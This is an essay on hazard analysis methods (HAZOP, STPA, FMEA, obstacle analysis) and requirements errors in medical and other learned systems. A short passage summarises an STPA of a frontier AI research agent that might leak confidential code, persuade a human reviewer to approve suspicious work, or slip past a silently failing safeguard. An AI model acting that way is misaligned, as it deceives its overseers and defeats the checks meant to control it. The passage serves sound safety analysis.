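Engineers in the chemical industry developed hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) about fifty years ago. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues describe the procedure in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. A team of specialists divides the system into nodes, each with its own function. For each node, the team combines an attribute, such as "flow", with a guideword, such as "no", "more", "late" or "other than". Each combination describes a deviation from what the designers intended. The team then asks what could cause the deviation and what harm could follow.

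In a chemical plant, "no flow" might describe a blocked pipe. In the emergency department, most of what flows is information, and the guidewords lead to deviations like these:

- "Absent", applied to the notes: the nurse has not typed them yet, so the software ranks the causes from the image alone.
- "Late", applied to the mark: it appears after the nurse has sent the patient back to a chair, and nobody looks at the screen again.
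- "As well as", applied to the cause: the patient has a tumour as well as heart failure.
- "Other than", applied to the cause: the patient has a disease other than those on the list.

The last deviation covers carbon monoxide poisoning, and before 2020 it would also have covered COVID-19. Writing it down gives the team grounds for a requirement, such as an output meaning "none of these" or a second check on every patient marked routine.

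The team finds this deviation only if it applies the guideword to the environment assumption D2, which states that every patient who cannot safely wait has a listed cause. Qi and colleagues explain that HAZOP assumes a problem can arise only when something deviates from the intended design. If the intention is "rank the listed causes", the software fulfils it even for the man with carbon monoxide poisoning. Questioning D2 resembles obstacle analysis, in which analysts start from a goal and look for conditions that would defeat it. A diagram of the software's data flows does not include D2, so a team that works only from the diagram will probably miss the problem.

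Hazard analysis can also miss harm caused by combinations of deviations, because teams usually consider one deviation at a time. Six flows and seven guidewords produce 42 deviations, which a team can discuss one by one, but they also produce 861 pairs. For example, a late mark or a nurse's short absence from the waiting room may do no harm on its own, but if both happen together, a patient can collapse before anybody notices.

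### STPA

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents caused by interactions as well as by broken parts. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In the emergency department, the loss is a patient's death or injury. One hazard is that a patient who cannot safely wait is left unwatched in the waiting room.

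The analysts then draw a control structure, which shows who or what controls each process, through which actions, and what information comes back. Here, hospital managers set the staffing and the rules for using the software. The nurse decides who goes to a doctor and who returns to the queue, partly on the basis of the software's mark. The doctor decides on treatment. Information comes back through the patients' readings and what staff see in the waiting room. Every controller also has a process model, its picture of the process it controls. A nurse's process model includes beliefs about how ill the patient is and what the mark means.

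Next, the analysts consider four ways in which each action could be unsafe. For the nurse's action of sending a patient back to the waiting room, these might be:

- The nurse does not do it when it is needed. A patient with a cold stays in the only treatment room while a sicker patient waits outside.
- The nurse does it when it is dangerous. The patient cannot safely wait.
- The nurse does it at the wrong time, before the mark has appeared.
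- It lasts too long. The patient sits there for three hours without another check.

The analysts describe these unsafe actions without naming any disease. In the final step, they look for loss scenarios, which are reasons each action might happen. The nurse may think a routine mark makes any dangerous illness unlikely, when it only makes the listed ones unlikely. The nurse may notice warning signs but follow the mark because the hospital tells staff to. The patient may have become worse after the X-ray, when the software was no longer receiving information. Or the finger sensor may show a normal oxygen level while the patient is dying.

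Each scenario suggests a requirement. The screen could list the causes the software considered, the nurse could have authority to override the mark, and a routine mark could expire unless someone takes new readings.

### Reaching a hazard without naming its cause

A careful team could find many of the same hazards with any of the three methods. The table shows what each one finds most easily.

| Method | Question | Hazards in the emergency department | Route to an unlisted disease |
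|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | How could each component fail? | Swapped image, frozen screen, faulty sensor | "Marks an urgent patient as routine", if the team counts this as a failure |
| HAZOP | How could each flow or condition differ from what the designers intended? | Late mark, incomplete notes, second disease | "A cause other than those on the list" |
| STPA | When would each decision be unsafe, and why? | Misunderstood mark, no further checks, overloaded staff | "Sends back a patient who cannot safely wait" |

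A hazard described this generally leads to equally general protection, such as taking new readings from every waiting patient every 20 minutes. Those readings could miss carbon monoxide poisoning, which takes a particular blood test to detect. The worksheet entry "a cause other than those on the list" would not lead anyone to order that test, because someone has to think of carbon monoxide first.

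The general entry is also hard to assess because, as with the catch-all hypothesis, the team has no figures for it. Under time pressure, the team may just write "low probability" and "staff will use their judgement", in which case the analysis has identified the hazard without making any patient safer.

### Adapting the methods to learned functions

FMEA has no natural place for a component that contributes to harm while working correctly. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, provide one by classifying hazardous outputs in two ways. An output is either accurate or in error, depending on how close it is to the right answer. It is also either expected or unexpected, depending on whether the developers could have anticipated it from their requirements and validation. This gives four modes, which the emergency department can illustrate:

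- Expected and accurate: the software correctly reports heart failure and leaves out the tumour, as its developers intended.
- Expected with error: it misses subtle collapsed lungs about as often as it did in testing.
- Unexpected and accurate: it reports "pneumonia" for a patient with COVID-19, which is correct, but staff do not isolate the patient.
- Unexpected with error: it ranks pneumonia first for the man with carbon monoxide poisoning and marks him as routine.

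An accurate output can be dangerous. If road workers have moved a lane but the old painted line is still visible, lane-keeping software may measure the distance to that line correctly and steer the car into the path of a vehicle in the next lane. An accuracy test that used the old line as the right answer would score the software's output as correct.

Smith and colleagues expect developers to prevent many of the expected modes by improving the training data and objectives. For the unexpected modes, they rely more on monitoring during use and on other parts of the system that can override the output. They propose using their list of modes alongside FMEA and do not claim that the list is complete. An "unexpected" category reminds analysts to look for surprises, but they still have to think of the surprises themselves.

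Qi and colleagues adapted HAZOP instead. Their method, HILLS, applies guidewords at three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the learned function, and the layers inside the function. They demonstrated it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. At the system level, they used the guideword "no action" to identify that the vehicle could drift in the current because its sensor had stopped sending data. At the development level, they used "wrong label" to identify possible mistakes by people labelling the training images.

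They also added the guidewords "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". The last means that some of the data cannot be labelled, as happened to the 40 hospital records whose final diagnosis was not on the list. A team that asked whether any record was "incapable" of receiving a label would have had to discuss those 40 before dropping them. For this deviation, Qi and colleagues suggest checking the labels and setting a minimum reliability for important objects, but neither remedy would add a missing disease to the list.

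HILLS can also create a lot of work, since every stage of development and every block of a neural network becomes a node. Qi's team suggests stopping before the innermost level if measures at the higher levels deal with all the hazards found. They tried to link the levels with a network of probabilities, but its numbers are only illustrative.

Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA for machine learning and called the result PHASE. They developed it through three cases: a warning system for premature babies in the Netherlands, automatic insulin dosing in Canada, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The warning system uses linear regression to estimate a baby's risk of sepsis before doctors suspect it, so they can order tests and start treatment sooner.

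The losses in this case include a baby's death or injury, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and a breach of privacy. The team drew separate control structures for collecting the data, developing the model and using it on the ward. One hazard was a clinician misdiagnosing a baby. An audit of the model alone might find acceptable accuracy, yet a clinician who trusts an imperfect alert too much, or does not understand what triggered it, can order the wrong test. Analysts can find this hazard only by considering the clinician and the software together.

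PHASE also makes analysts ask who is really in control. The software advises doctors if they may ignore the alert, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software in effect controls part of their work, even if its manual calls it decision support. The same would be true of the urgent mark if managers disciplined nurses for overriding it.

Rismani and colleagues also add a type of loss scenario for changes after the analysis. For example, developers may retrain a model, or a hospital may use it for more patients, while staff and safeguards still depend on the old version. Ordinary STPA can represent such changes, but they came up often enough in the cases studied to deserve their own type.

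The sepsis case shows that analysts can use the method on a medical alert, but it provides no figures on whether babies would be safer as a result. The lead author did the analysis after one preliminary meeting with the developers, using a published article as the main source, and then checked the results against the literature and with experts.

### What analyses of medical systems have found

Researchers at the University of York have worked with hospitals on more detailed cases. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) studies software from the company Paige at one UK National Health Service site. The software examines digital slides of prostate biopsies. If it finds suspicious tissue, it marks the most suspicious point, maps all the suspicious areas and grades the cancer.

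A team with clinical, machine learning and safety expertise drew the hospital's workflow and applied the guidewords "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "incorrect". It found eight hazards. The hazard from "omission" was a missed cancer, from "commission" a false alarm, and from "late" a delayed result. The other five came from "incorrect". In all five, the software correctly flags the slide but gets something else wrong, such as the marked point, the map or the grade.

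Four of the eight hazards then occurred in the hospital. In one case, the software flagged a slide that showed only inflammation, although the patient had cancer in another sample. In another, the slide contained cancer but the software marked a point on benign tissue. Marking the wrong point can affect the diagnosis. In an earlier study, before the software had the map, a pathologist correctly called a slide cancerous. The software also classified it as cancerous but marked a benign spot, and the pathologist changed the diagnosis to benign.

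The York team compared its results with the hazard log from the software's development. None of the eight hazards was completely new. Four were more precise versions of a general entry about errors in measuring or grading cancer. Three of these concerned the map, which was not part of the version approved in the United States, and the fourth arose from using the detection and grading modules together. The local analysis added the detail that staff needed to deal with these four hazards.

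The local analysis also examined a risk created by a privacy measure. The hospital removed patients' identities from slides before sending them to the software, so a result could be returned to the wrong patient. To reduce this risk, the hospital used a unique web link for each patient. The team left its estimate of the overall risk unchanged because the extra step raised the risk and the links lowered it.

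Some of the team's decisions would be wrong for another system. The team set aside the guideword "early" because an early result had no practical meaning in this workflow. In the emergency department, an early ranking could mean the software had not yet received half of the notes. For seven of the eight hazards, the controls include an instruction that the pathologist should make the final decision. The pathologist who switched from a right answer to a wrong one shows how that control can fail. Jia and colleagues recognise part of this problem and would raise their severity rating for a misplaced point if it made pathologists search the rest of the tissue less carefully.

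Another York study, *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023), applied HAZOP guidewords to the training data for a system that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes are at high risk of high blood pressure. The team used "no" to identify an ethnic group that might be missing from the data, "more" to identify an excess of patients with a high body mass index, and "early" to identify measurements that were out of date by the time of diagnosis.

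The database had more than 42,000 rows and 14,000 kinds of clinical record. Analysing all of them was infeasible, so the team kept 20 of the most frequent kinds related to diabetes. It then trained a model on these and used the model's ranking of their importance to decide where to start the safety analysis. This is a sensible way to save time, but it directs attention towards common records that the model already uses. The analysts would never see a rare measurement that the model should have used but did not.

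A clinical expert on the project also noticed that a missing result can itself be a warning, for instance when a patient was too ill to come to the clinic. But the developers had filled such gaps with estimated values to train the model. Ryan Conmy and colleagues relied on the doctor's conversation with the patient to recover the lost information.

All these analyses begin with a description of the system. In *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues proposed combining this description with a search through the errors the system actually makes. Auditors look for patterns in the errors, compare groups of patients and try inputs designed to make the system fail. Also in 2022, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published an audit of a hip fracture detector that had outperformed radiologists in a test. When they tried the detector on data from elsewhere, the balance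 between missed fractures and false alarms shifted. The detector also made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease. The audit could reveal these weaknesses without anyone having predicted them, but only because the test images included such patients.

### Would another team find the same hazards?

None of these studies measured how many hazards its method missed, and none compared hazard lists from two independent teams analysing the same system. The York comparison with the development log comes closest, but two of the co-authors worked for Paige, so the two analyses were not independent.

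There are reasons to expect analysts to disagree. Qi and colleagues describe the choice of guidewords as subjective, since experts may use different words for the same cause. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values and assumptions affect the result, and that less careful analysts can leave out the social factors PHASE is meant to include. They recommend having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. The lists could also be used to estimate what all the analysts had missed.

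*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of the company's service reliability. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This gives a rough idea of the method's usefulness, and it is better evidence than a list of plausible hazards because the incidents really happened. But calculating a detection rate also requires the number of major incidents that the analysis would not have prevented.

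### What a manufacturer could have foreseen

For a medical device, the search for hazards also has a formal limit. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to identify only known and foreseeable hazards, in normal use and in fault conditions, and then to consider the reasonably foreseeable sequences of events through which each hazard could expose somebody to harm. Some such limit is necessary because no manufacturer could identify every hazard. This limit also applies to learned systems, because ISO's 2026 guidance on machine learning adds no new requirements.

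How much the duty covers depends on how generally one describes the hazard. Nobody in 2018 could have foreseen COVID-19 itself, but after SARS a manufacturer could have foreseen that some new infection would make patients breathless. A HAZOP team that applied "other than" to the list of causes would have written this possibility down.

A hazard can reasonably be called foreseeable if its description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. Without this test, a manufacturer could object that everything is foreseeable, because anyone can write "something unexpected happens" on a worksheet. That entry suggests no particular precaution, whereas "a new respiratory infection" suggests an output for unknown causes and a way to isolate patients. By this test, the manufacturer should have prepared for an unlisted infection, but nobody could blame it for having no COVID-19 label.

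### From one function to every function

All the medical systems in these studies have a defined function. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this makes the systems' hazards predictable, since analysts can work them out from the function and the place where people use the system. With a general-purpose system such as a large language model, analysts would have to consider every function anyone might ask of it, in every environment. A specific function can also remove hazards. For example, software for medical advice doesn't need to query its underlying language model about how to make chemical weapons, and its designers can block such queries.

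Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some hazards of AI are unlike those of traditional machines and that analysts may need new methods. In the meantime, they suggest imagining a person doing the same job badly or maliciously. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter, and in less than a day malicious users had taught it to make racist remarks. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have anticipated this.

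For the emergency department, analysts who compare the software with people would think of swapped notes, tiredness and fixing on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. They would be less likely to think of the problem with chest drains, because no competent radiologist needs to see a drain to recognise a collapsed lung. The open environment also weakens the argument from specific functions. Analysts who know the software's job can foresee that a patient might wait too long, but they cannot list every reason from that knowledge alone.

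Mylius nevertheless applied STPA to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. He was responding to the safety frameworks of the companies that develop such models, which mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic method for finding hazards. His example is an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might send confidential code outside it. He names six possible losses, assumes 18 hazards, and follows one hazard in detail through four unsafe actions.

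He found that a software bug could make a safeguard fail without anyone noticing, or the agent might persuade a human reviewer to approve suspicious work. Staff might also detect a problem but delay shutting the agent down because the company wanted the research finished, while the security team lacked the authority to insist. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this last cause, because it depends on how the company makes decisions.

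These results contradict Bloomfield and Rushby less than they might seem to. The model is general-purpose, but Mylius analysed one deployment with a defined task, known staff and a fixed set of tools. He also took his hazards from an earlier threat analysis. He therefore showed that STPA can find ways a known danger might arise, but did not test whether it can discover the dangers of a general-purpose model. Nor did he compare STPA with another method, and he says other systematic approaches might have found the same causes.

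Rismani and colleagues had the same difficulty with image generators. "Use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for deciding which hazards anyone could control, so they narrowed it to generating and sharing a particular product, such as a storyboard for a video. They could then continue the analysis.

The practical approach is therefore to analyse each deployment separately. Mylius argues that companies could reuse parts of an analysis, and that language models could do more of the work once STPA has divided it into small tasks. Analysts could then cover many more deployments, but only those they know about. A doctor who asks a general chatbot about a breathless patient creates a new deployment in seconds, and the hospital and the chatbot's developer may both be unaware of it.

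## Requirements errors and where they come from

A requirements error is a missing, wrong or ambiguous requirement or environment assumption that lets a system meet its specification and still do harm. A team that has found a hazard can still make such an error by writing the wrong requirement for it, or by basing the right requirement on a false belief about the hospital. The relation D, S ⊨ R helps to sort these errors because it separates what the team believes about the environment (D), what the system must do (S) and what people want to be true (R).

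### Sorting the errors

An environment assumption can be false or missing. D2 is the assumption that every patient who cannot safely wait has a listed cause, and the man with carbon monoxide poisoning is a counterexample. The reasoning from D and S to R was valid, but it relied on this false assumption.

A requirement can also differ from what people want. R requires that urgent patients see a doctor within ten minutes of the X-ray, but a patient can die in a two-hour queue for the X-ray without anyone violating R. The hospital cares about the time since the patient arrived. The team may have counted from the X-ray because that is when the software starts work.

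Finally, the specification may fail to meet the requirement even if every assumption is true. S allows the software one minute and D3 allows the staff nine, for a total of ten. If S allowed the software five minutes, a patient could wait 14 minutes. An analyst can find this mistake by checking the argument on paper. That check cannot reveal a false assumption or an unwanted requirement, because it takes D and R as given.

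Ambiguous wording can cause any of these errors. "Within ten minutes of the X-ray" could mean ten minutes after the radiographer takes the image or ten minutes after it reaches the software. If the developers and the staff read it differently, both can do what they think they agreed to, and the patient may still wait too long.

Knowing which statement is false does not settle which one to change. The developers could add carbon monoxide to the list of causes or give the software an output meaning "none of these". The hospital could instead limit R to the listed causes and make a nurse responsible for everybody else.

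### Why verification finds only departures from S

Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, write verification and validation as separate formulas. Let P be the program and M the computer it runs on. Verification aims to show that

P, M ⊨ S,

and validation aims to show that

D, P, M ⊨ R.

The verification formula contains neither D nor R, so a correct proof of it remains valid even if D is false or nobody wants R. Verification can therefore find only places where the program departs from S.

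The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software came from the slower Ariane 4, and the new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the space the software reserved for it. Lavazza and Morasca attribute the loss to an inadequate description of the possible horizontal speeds, which is an error in D. Tests that used the Ariane 4's range of speeds would have passed.

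Writing the program twice does not solve the problem either. If the hospital paid two companies to build software to the same S and compared the outputs, both programs would mark the man with carbon monoxide poisoning as routine, so the comparison would not reveal the error. Separate teams also share ordinary mistakes. Prokop, writing about aerospace software, cites an experiment in which programs written to one specification failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

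### Voyager and Galileo

The best-known evidence on where such errors start comes from two NASA missions to the outer planets, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors that testers found during integration and system testing of the spacecraft software. She classified 87 errors in Voyager and 122 in Galileo as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. For each one, she looked for the fault in the program, the human mistake behind it, and the weakness in the development process that had made the mistake likely.

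She sorted the program faults into four kinds:

- Behavioural faults: the software performs a required function incorrectly. These made up 52 per cent of the safety-related errors in Voyager and 47 per cent in Galileo, or about 45 and 57 errors.
- Operating faults: the software leaves out an operation it needs, often a check that incoming data are reasonable.
- Conditional faults: a limit or condition has the wrong value. Of all the errors of this kind, 73 per cent were safety-related.
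- Interface faults: the software interacts incorrectly with another part of the system.

Most interface faults began with poor communication between teams, often between the software developers and the engineers responsible for the whole spacecraft. The other faults arose mainly because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of that sort, the requirement was missing. Errors without safety effects more often came from the later design work.

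The testers caught all these errors before launch, so the study leaves out mistakes they could not recognise, such as those caused by a false belief they shared with the developers. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, partly filled this gap by including spacecraft already in flight. They read 463 reports of unexpected behaviour from tests of the Mars Exploration Rovers and nearly 200 reports of critical problems on seven earlier spacecraft after launch. Among test reports that concerned the flight software, 46 of 218 involved a missing or incomplete requirement. After launch, 11 of 44 did, so thorough testing had not uncovered all such problems.

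In another 31 of the test reports, the tester had mistaken correct behaviour for a fault. One tester expected a switched-off unit to reject commands, but it carried them out when it restarted, as the specification required. Lutz and Mikulski recommend acting on such reports, because behaviour that surprises a tester may later surprise an operator.

All these spacecraft came from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But a later NASA review (2013) also traced most of its 130 root causes to poor understanding of what a function or interface had to do, rather than to coding errors.

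### Training data as a specification

A developer who misunderstands a written requirement can go back and read it again. With a learned function, there may be no sentence to read. The developers of the emergency department software collected past patients' records and let a training algorithm choose the function f that makes

(1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible. Here xᵢ is the image and notes of patient i, yᵢ is the label on that patient's record, n is the number of patients, and L is the penalty for the difference between the function's answer and the label.

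Each part of the formula works as a requirement, whether or not anybody discussed it. The choice of records determines which patients count, the labels determine what counts as a right answer, and the penalty determines how bad each mistake is. Developers often leave the penalty at a standard setting. Challen and colleagues describe a comparison of a learned system with dermatologists, in which both had difficulty telling harmless moles from cancerous ones. Unlike the system, the dermatologists erred on the side of calling moles cancerous, which made them less accurate but safer. A penalty that treats all mistakes alike amounts to a requirement no doctor would have approved, that missing a cancer be treated as no worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

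Training data can also contain patterns that nobody intended as rules. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Its developers never specified that an animal in snow is a bear, but that rule fit their photographs. For inputs between the training examples, safety also depends on the assumption that the right answers change smoothly from one example to the next. This is not always true, since a chest X-ray showing a small collapsed lung can look very much like a normal one.

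A model can be trained successfully even if these unwritten requirements are wrong. Salay and Czarnecki point out that training cannot count as verification, because a trained model is correct by construction with respect to its training set, within the limits of the model and the algorithm. Testing the model on other records from the same hospital has a related weakness, since the labels in those records usually reflect the same unwritten requirements.

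Individual failures are also harder to interpret. Lavazza and Morasca argue that a failure in conventional software means somebody made a mistake in the specification or the program. Developers of learned systems expect some failures, because they turned to data when they couldn't describe the environment well enough to write rules. One wrong answer may therefore be ordinary imprecision. To find a requirements error, somebody has to notice that many answers, including some scored as correct, follow from a false statement. Researchers identified such a statement in each of three well-documented medical cases.

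### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But another method, trained on the same kind of records, produced readable rules, and one of them assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with asthma.

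In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues explained why pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without it. Asthma made their pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment more than offset the added risk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of the patients with asthma would die at home, that intensive care reduces this to 5 per cent, and that 10 per cent of patients without asthma die under ordinary care. The recorded death rates are then 5 per cent for patients with asthma and 10 per cent for those without, and a model that learns these rates predicts the records correctly. If the hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, it withdraws the intensive care that made the prediction correct, and the death rate among patients with asthma rises to 20 per cent.

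The false statement is the assumption in D that a patient's risk of dying under the care in the records equals that patient's risk at home. Any doctor who admitted such patients could have corrected it. More records from the same hospitals would have increased the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Someone found the error because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to object to it.

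The project's researchers decided against using the neural networks because, although they could have corrected the pattern for asthma, the networks might have learned similar ones that nobody could see. Caruana's team later used records from 14,199 patients to train a model that adds up a separate, visible contribution from each factor. This model also rated asthma as protective, but a doctor could remove that contribution by hand. Its AUC was about 0.86, slightly better than less readable methods on the same data. Someone reviewing a readable model may still accept a false pattern that sounds medically plausible.

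### A sepsis warning that followed the doctors

Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, supplies a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Epic developed the first version on about 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They used 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63.

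At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18 per cent. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, or 12 per cent of the flagged stays and 33 per cent of all sepsis cases. Doctors had started antibiotics in time for most of those 843. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the group for whom an alert was most useful.

A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), tested the model with its scores cut off at different times. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The last figure is barely better than guessing, so much of the model's apparent predictive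 ability came from data that reflected what doctors already suspected.

Here the error was in R. The hospitals wanted a warning before staff suspected sepsis, but the development process counted a high score for a patient with sepsis as a success no matter when it appeared. Epic's developers could have known this, because they had included antibiotic orders among the inputs, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. A test that ignored everything after the first sign of suspicion would have exposed the problem before any hospital bought the model.

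Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the health news outlet STAT, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, relied less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. These changes address the right fault, but local training alone does not fix the timing, because a hospital that trains on its own records still has to exclude data recorded after its doctors began to suspect sepsis.

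### Cost as a stand-in for need

US health systems run programmes that give very sick patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that chooses candidates for these programmes by predicting how much each patient's care will cost in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically considered patients in the top 3 per cent of predicted cost for its programme. The data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

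The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so it met its specification. But at the score that qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. When the researchers simulated a selection that gave equally sick patients equal priority, the share of Black patients among those who qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

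The false statement was again an environment assumption, that the patients who will cost the most are those who need the most help. This is roughly true, since sick people do cost more, but unequal access to American health care was already well documented, so the manufacturer or any health economist could have questioned it. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs could not have exposed the error, however many patients the test included. Obermeyer's team found it by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. The team then worked with the manufacturer to train a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the disparity in illness by 84 per cent.

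### Obstacle analysis

In all three cases, somebody looked outside the labels for a fact that contradicted an unwritten assumption. Obstacle analysis is a way to search for such facts before release. According to *Generating obstacle conditions for requirements completeness*, by Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, one reason teams need it is that people naturally imagine systems whose software and surroundings always behave as expected, so they leave out requirements for when they do not.

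Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, start from a goal G, which can be a requirement or an assumption about the environment. Let Dom be everything the analysts have stated about the domain. A condition O is an obstacle to G if

O, Dom ⊨ ¬G

and O does not contradict Dom. The goal must fail whenever the obstacle occurs, and the obstacle must be possible as far as the analysts know.

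The example comes from a real aircraft incident. Pilots slow a landed aircraft by reversing the thrust of its engines, so reverse thrust should work whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. The software cannot sense this movement directly, so it enables reverse thrust when the wheels are turning. The designers assume that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft moves on the runway.

The analysts negate the assumption, which gives "the aircraft is moving on the runway and its wheels are not turning". They then ask what could make that true. Suppose they know that wheels can turn only if they are out, nothing is blocking them, and the tyres are not aquaplaning, which means sliding on a film of water. Each condition yields an obstacle:

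- O₁: the aircraft is moving on the runway and its wheels are not out.
- O₂: it is moving on the runway and something is blocking its wheels.
- O₃: it is moving on the runway and aquaplaning.

The analysts then revise the design. They can prevent an obstacle, assign the task to somebody or something else, weaken the goal, or limit the damage from an obstacle they accept will sometimes occur. For O₃, the designers could add a second signal that does not depend on the wheels.

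A set of obstacles is complete if ruling them all out guarantees the goal:

¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom ⊨ G.

The three runway obstacles meet this condition only if Dom also contains the statement that the wheels of a moving aircraft always turn when they are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning. Van Lamsweerde and Letier stress that completeness depends on what the analysts know about the domain. If there is a fourth way to stop a wheel that nobody knows about, the analysts may add this statement to Dom even though it is false, and prove their list complete. The proof is valid, but one of its premises is the closed-world assumption.

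The same thing happens in the emergency department. Here the goal is the claim in D2 that every patient who cannot safely wait has a listed cause. Its negation, that some such patient has an unlisted cause, is complete by definition as a single obstacle, because ruling it out establishes the goal. But as with the similar HAZOP entry, analysts cannot tell from it what to test for, so they have to divide it into carbon monoxide poisoning, severe anaemia and other specific causes. That more useful list is complete only if Dom includes the assumption that no further causes exist, and nobody can justify that assumption in an open environment.

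Even an incomplete list can be useful. In the pneumonia case, the analysts could have taken "patients whom the model rates as low-risk will survive at home" as the goal and asked what could make such a patient die at home. That question leads quickly to the possibility that these patients survived in the records because of treatment they would not get at home. An analyst can ask it without thinking of asthma, and a doctor who hears it can name asthma as an example.

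### Working back from failures

In their 2026 framework for learned systems, Bennaceur and colleagues use obstacle analysis in the opposite direction, starting from braking failures in their simulator and looking for a condition that explains a group of them. Repeated failures involving children led them to the obstacle "the pedestrian appears too small", which they then used to choose among repairs.

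In the scenarios that Bennaceur's team set out to repair, the first system hit the child in every run. A larger detection model was more accurate on average, but the car still braked too late at short distances. Bennaceur's team attributes this to the larger model's slower processing. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the model took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves about two centimetres in that time. Retraining with 50 examples of failures achieved almost nothing, but retraining with 1,000 images of child pedestrians eliminated the collisions in normal weather.

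The team also tried keeping the original model and changing the system around it. The car braked gently once the model's confidence that it had detected a pedestrian reached 30 per cent, and braked fully above 85 per cent. With this change, the car hit the child in 2 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 1 and 26 per cent.

These repairs are standard techniques, and the researchers do not claim to have separated the framework's contribution from that of the repairs. The framework links each repair to the assumption or requirement that failed, which a list of bugs would not do. No drivers, pedestrians or practising engineers took part, so the evaluation does not show whether people could agree on which failures to tolerate. The researchers also acknowledge that the cycle of repairs may never end, since each change can create new failures.

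The framework discards failures in situations outside the stated conditions of use and calls them spurious. This step needs particular care because whoever decides which failures are spurious also decides what the requirement covers. The team counted failures in moderate fog as genuine and those in extreme fog as spurious. Without such a filter, engineers would spend their time on impossible scenes. But a hospital that applied it carelessly could dismiss the death of the man with carbon monoxide poisoning because his illness was outside the intended use.

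### Omissions that nobody could have avoided

The asthma, sepsis and cost errors were all avoidable, because somebody at the time knew the missing fact. But a team listing causes of breathlessness in 2018 could not have included COVID-19, which raises the question of whether leaving it out was an error.

D2 was an error, if "error" describes the statement. Its claim about every future patient turned out to be false in 2020. The software then gave wrong answers for the same logical reason as with carbon monoxide, and the hospital needed to revise D2 in the same way. The statement needs correcting even if its authors could not have known better and nobody deserves blame.

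Omissions that engineers could not have avoided should still be called errors, because a hospital that doesn't treat an unforeseeable gap as an error may close the incident report without changing anything. One objection is that every system in an open environment then contains errors, so the word loses its force. Engineers might prefer to keep it for omissions they could have avoided, since no training or procedure can prevent the rest. That difference is a good reason to record the two kinds separately.

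The line between them depends on who might have known and how much effort it would have taken to ask. Omitting carbon monoxide poisoning was plainly avoidable. An interaction between two of the 14,000 kinds of record in the diabetes database may be discoverable in principle, but finding it would take more effort than any project would make.

Of the 11 missing spacecraft requirements that Lutz and Mikulski found after launch, four arose because hardware had failed or degraded, and seven because of unusual events. In one case, an unexpected outflow of debris temporarily blinded the spacecraft, so it had difficulty determining its position. Engineers can foresee that something will eventually interfere with a sensor, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted the debris. The earlier Voyager and Galileo study recommended specifying how software should behave under unexpected conditions.

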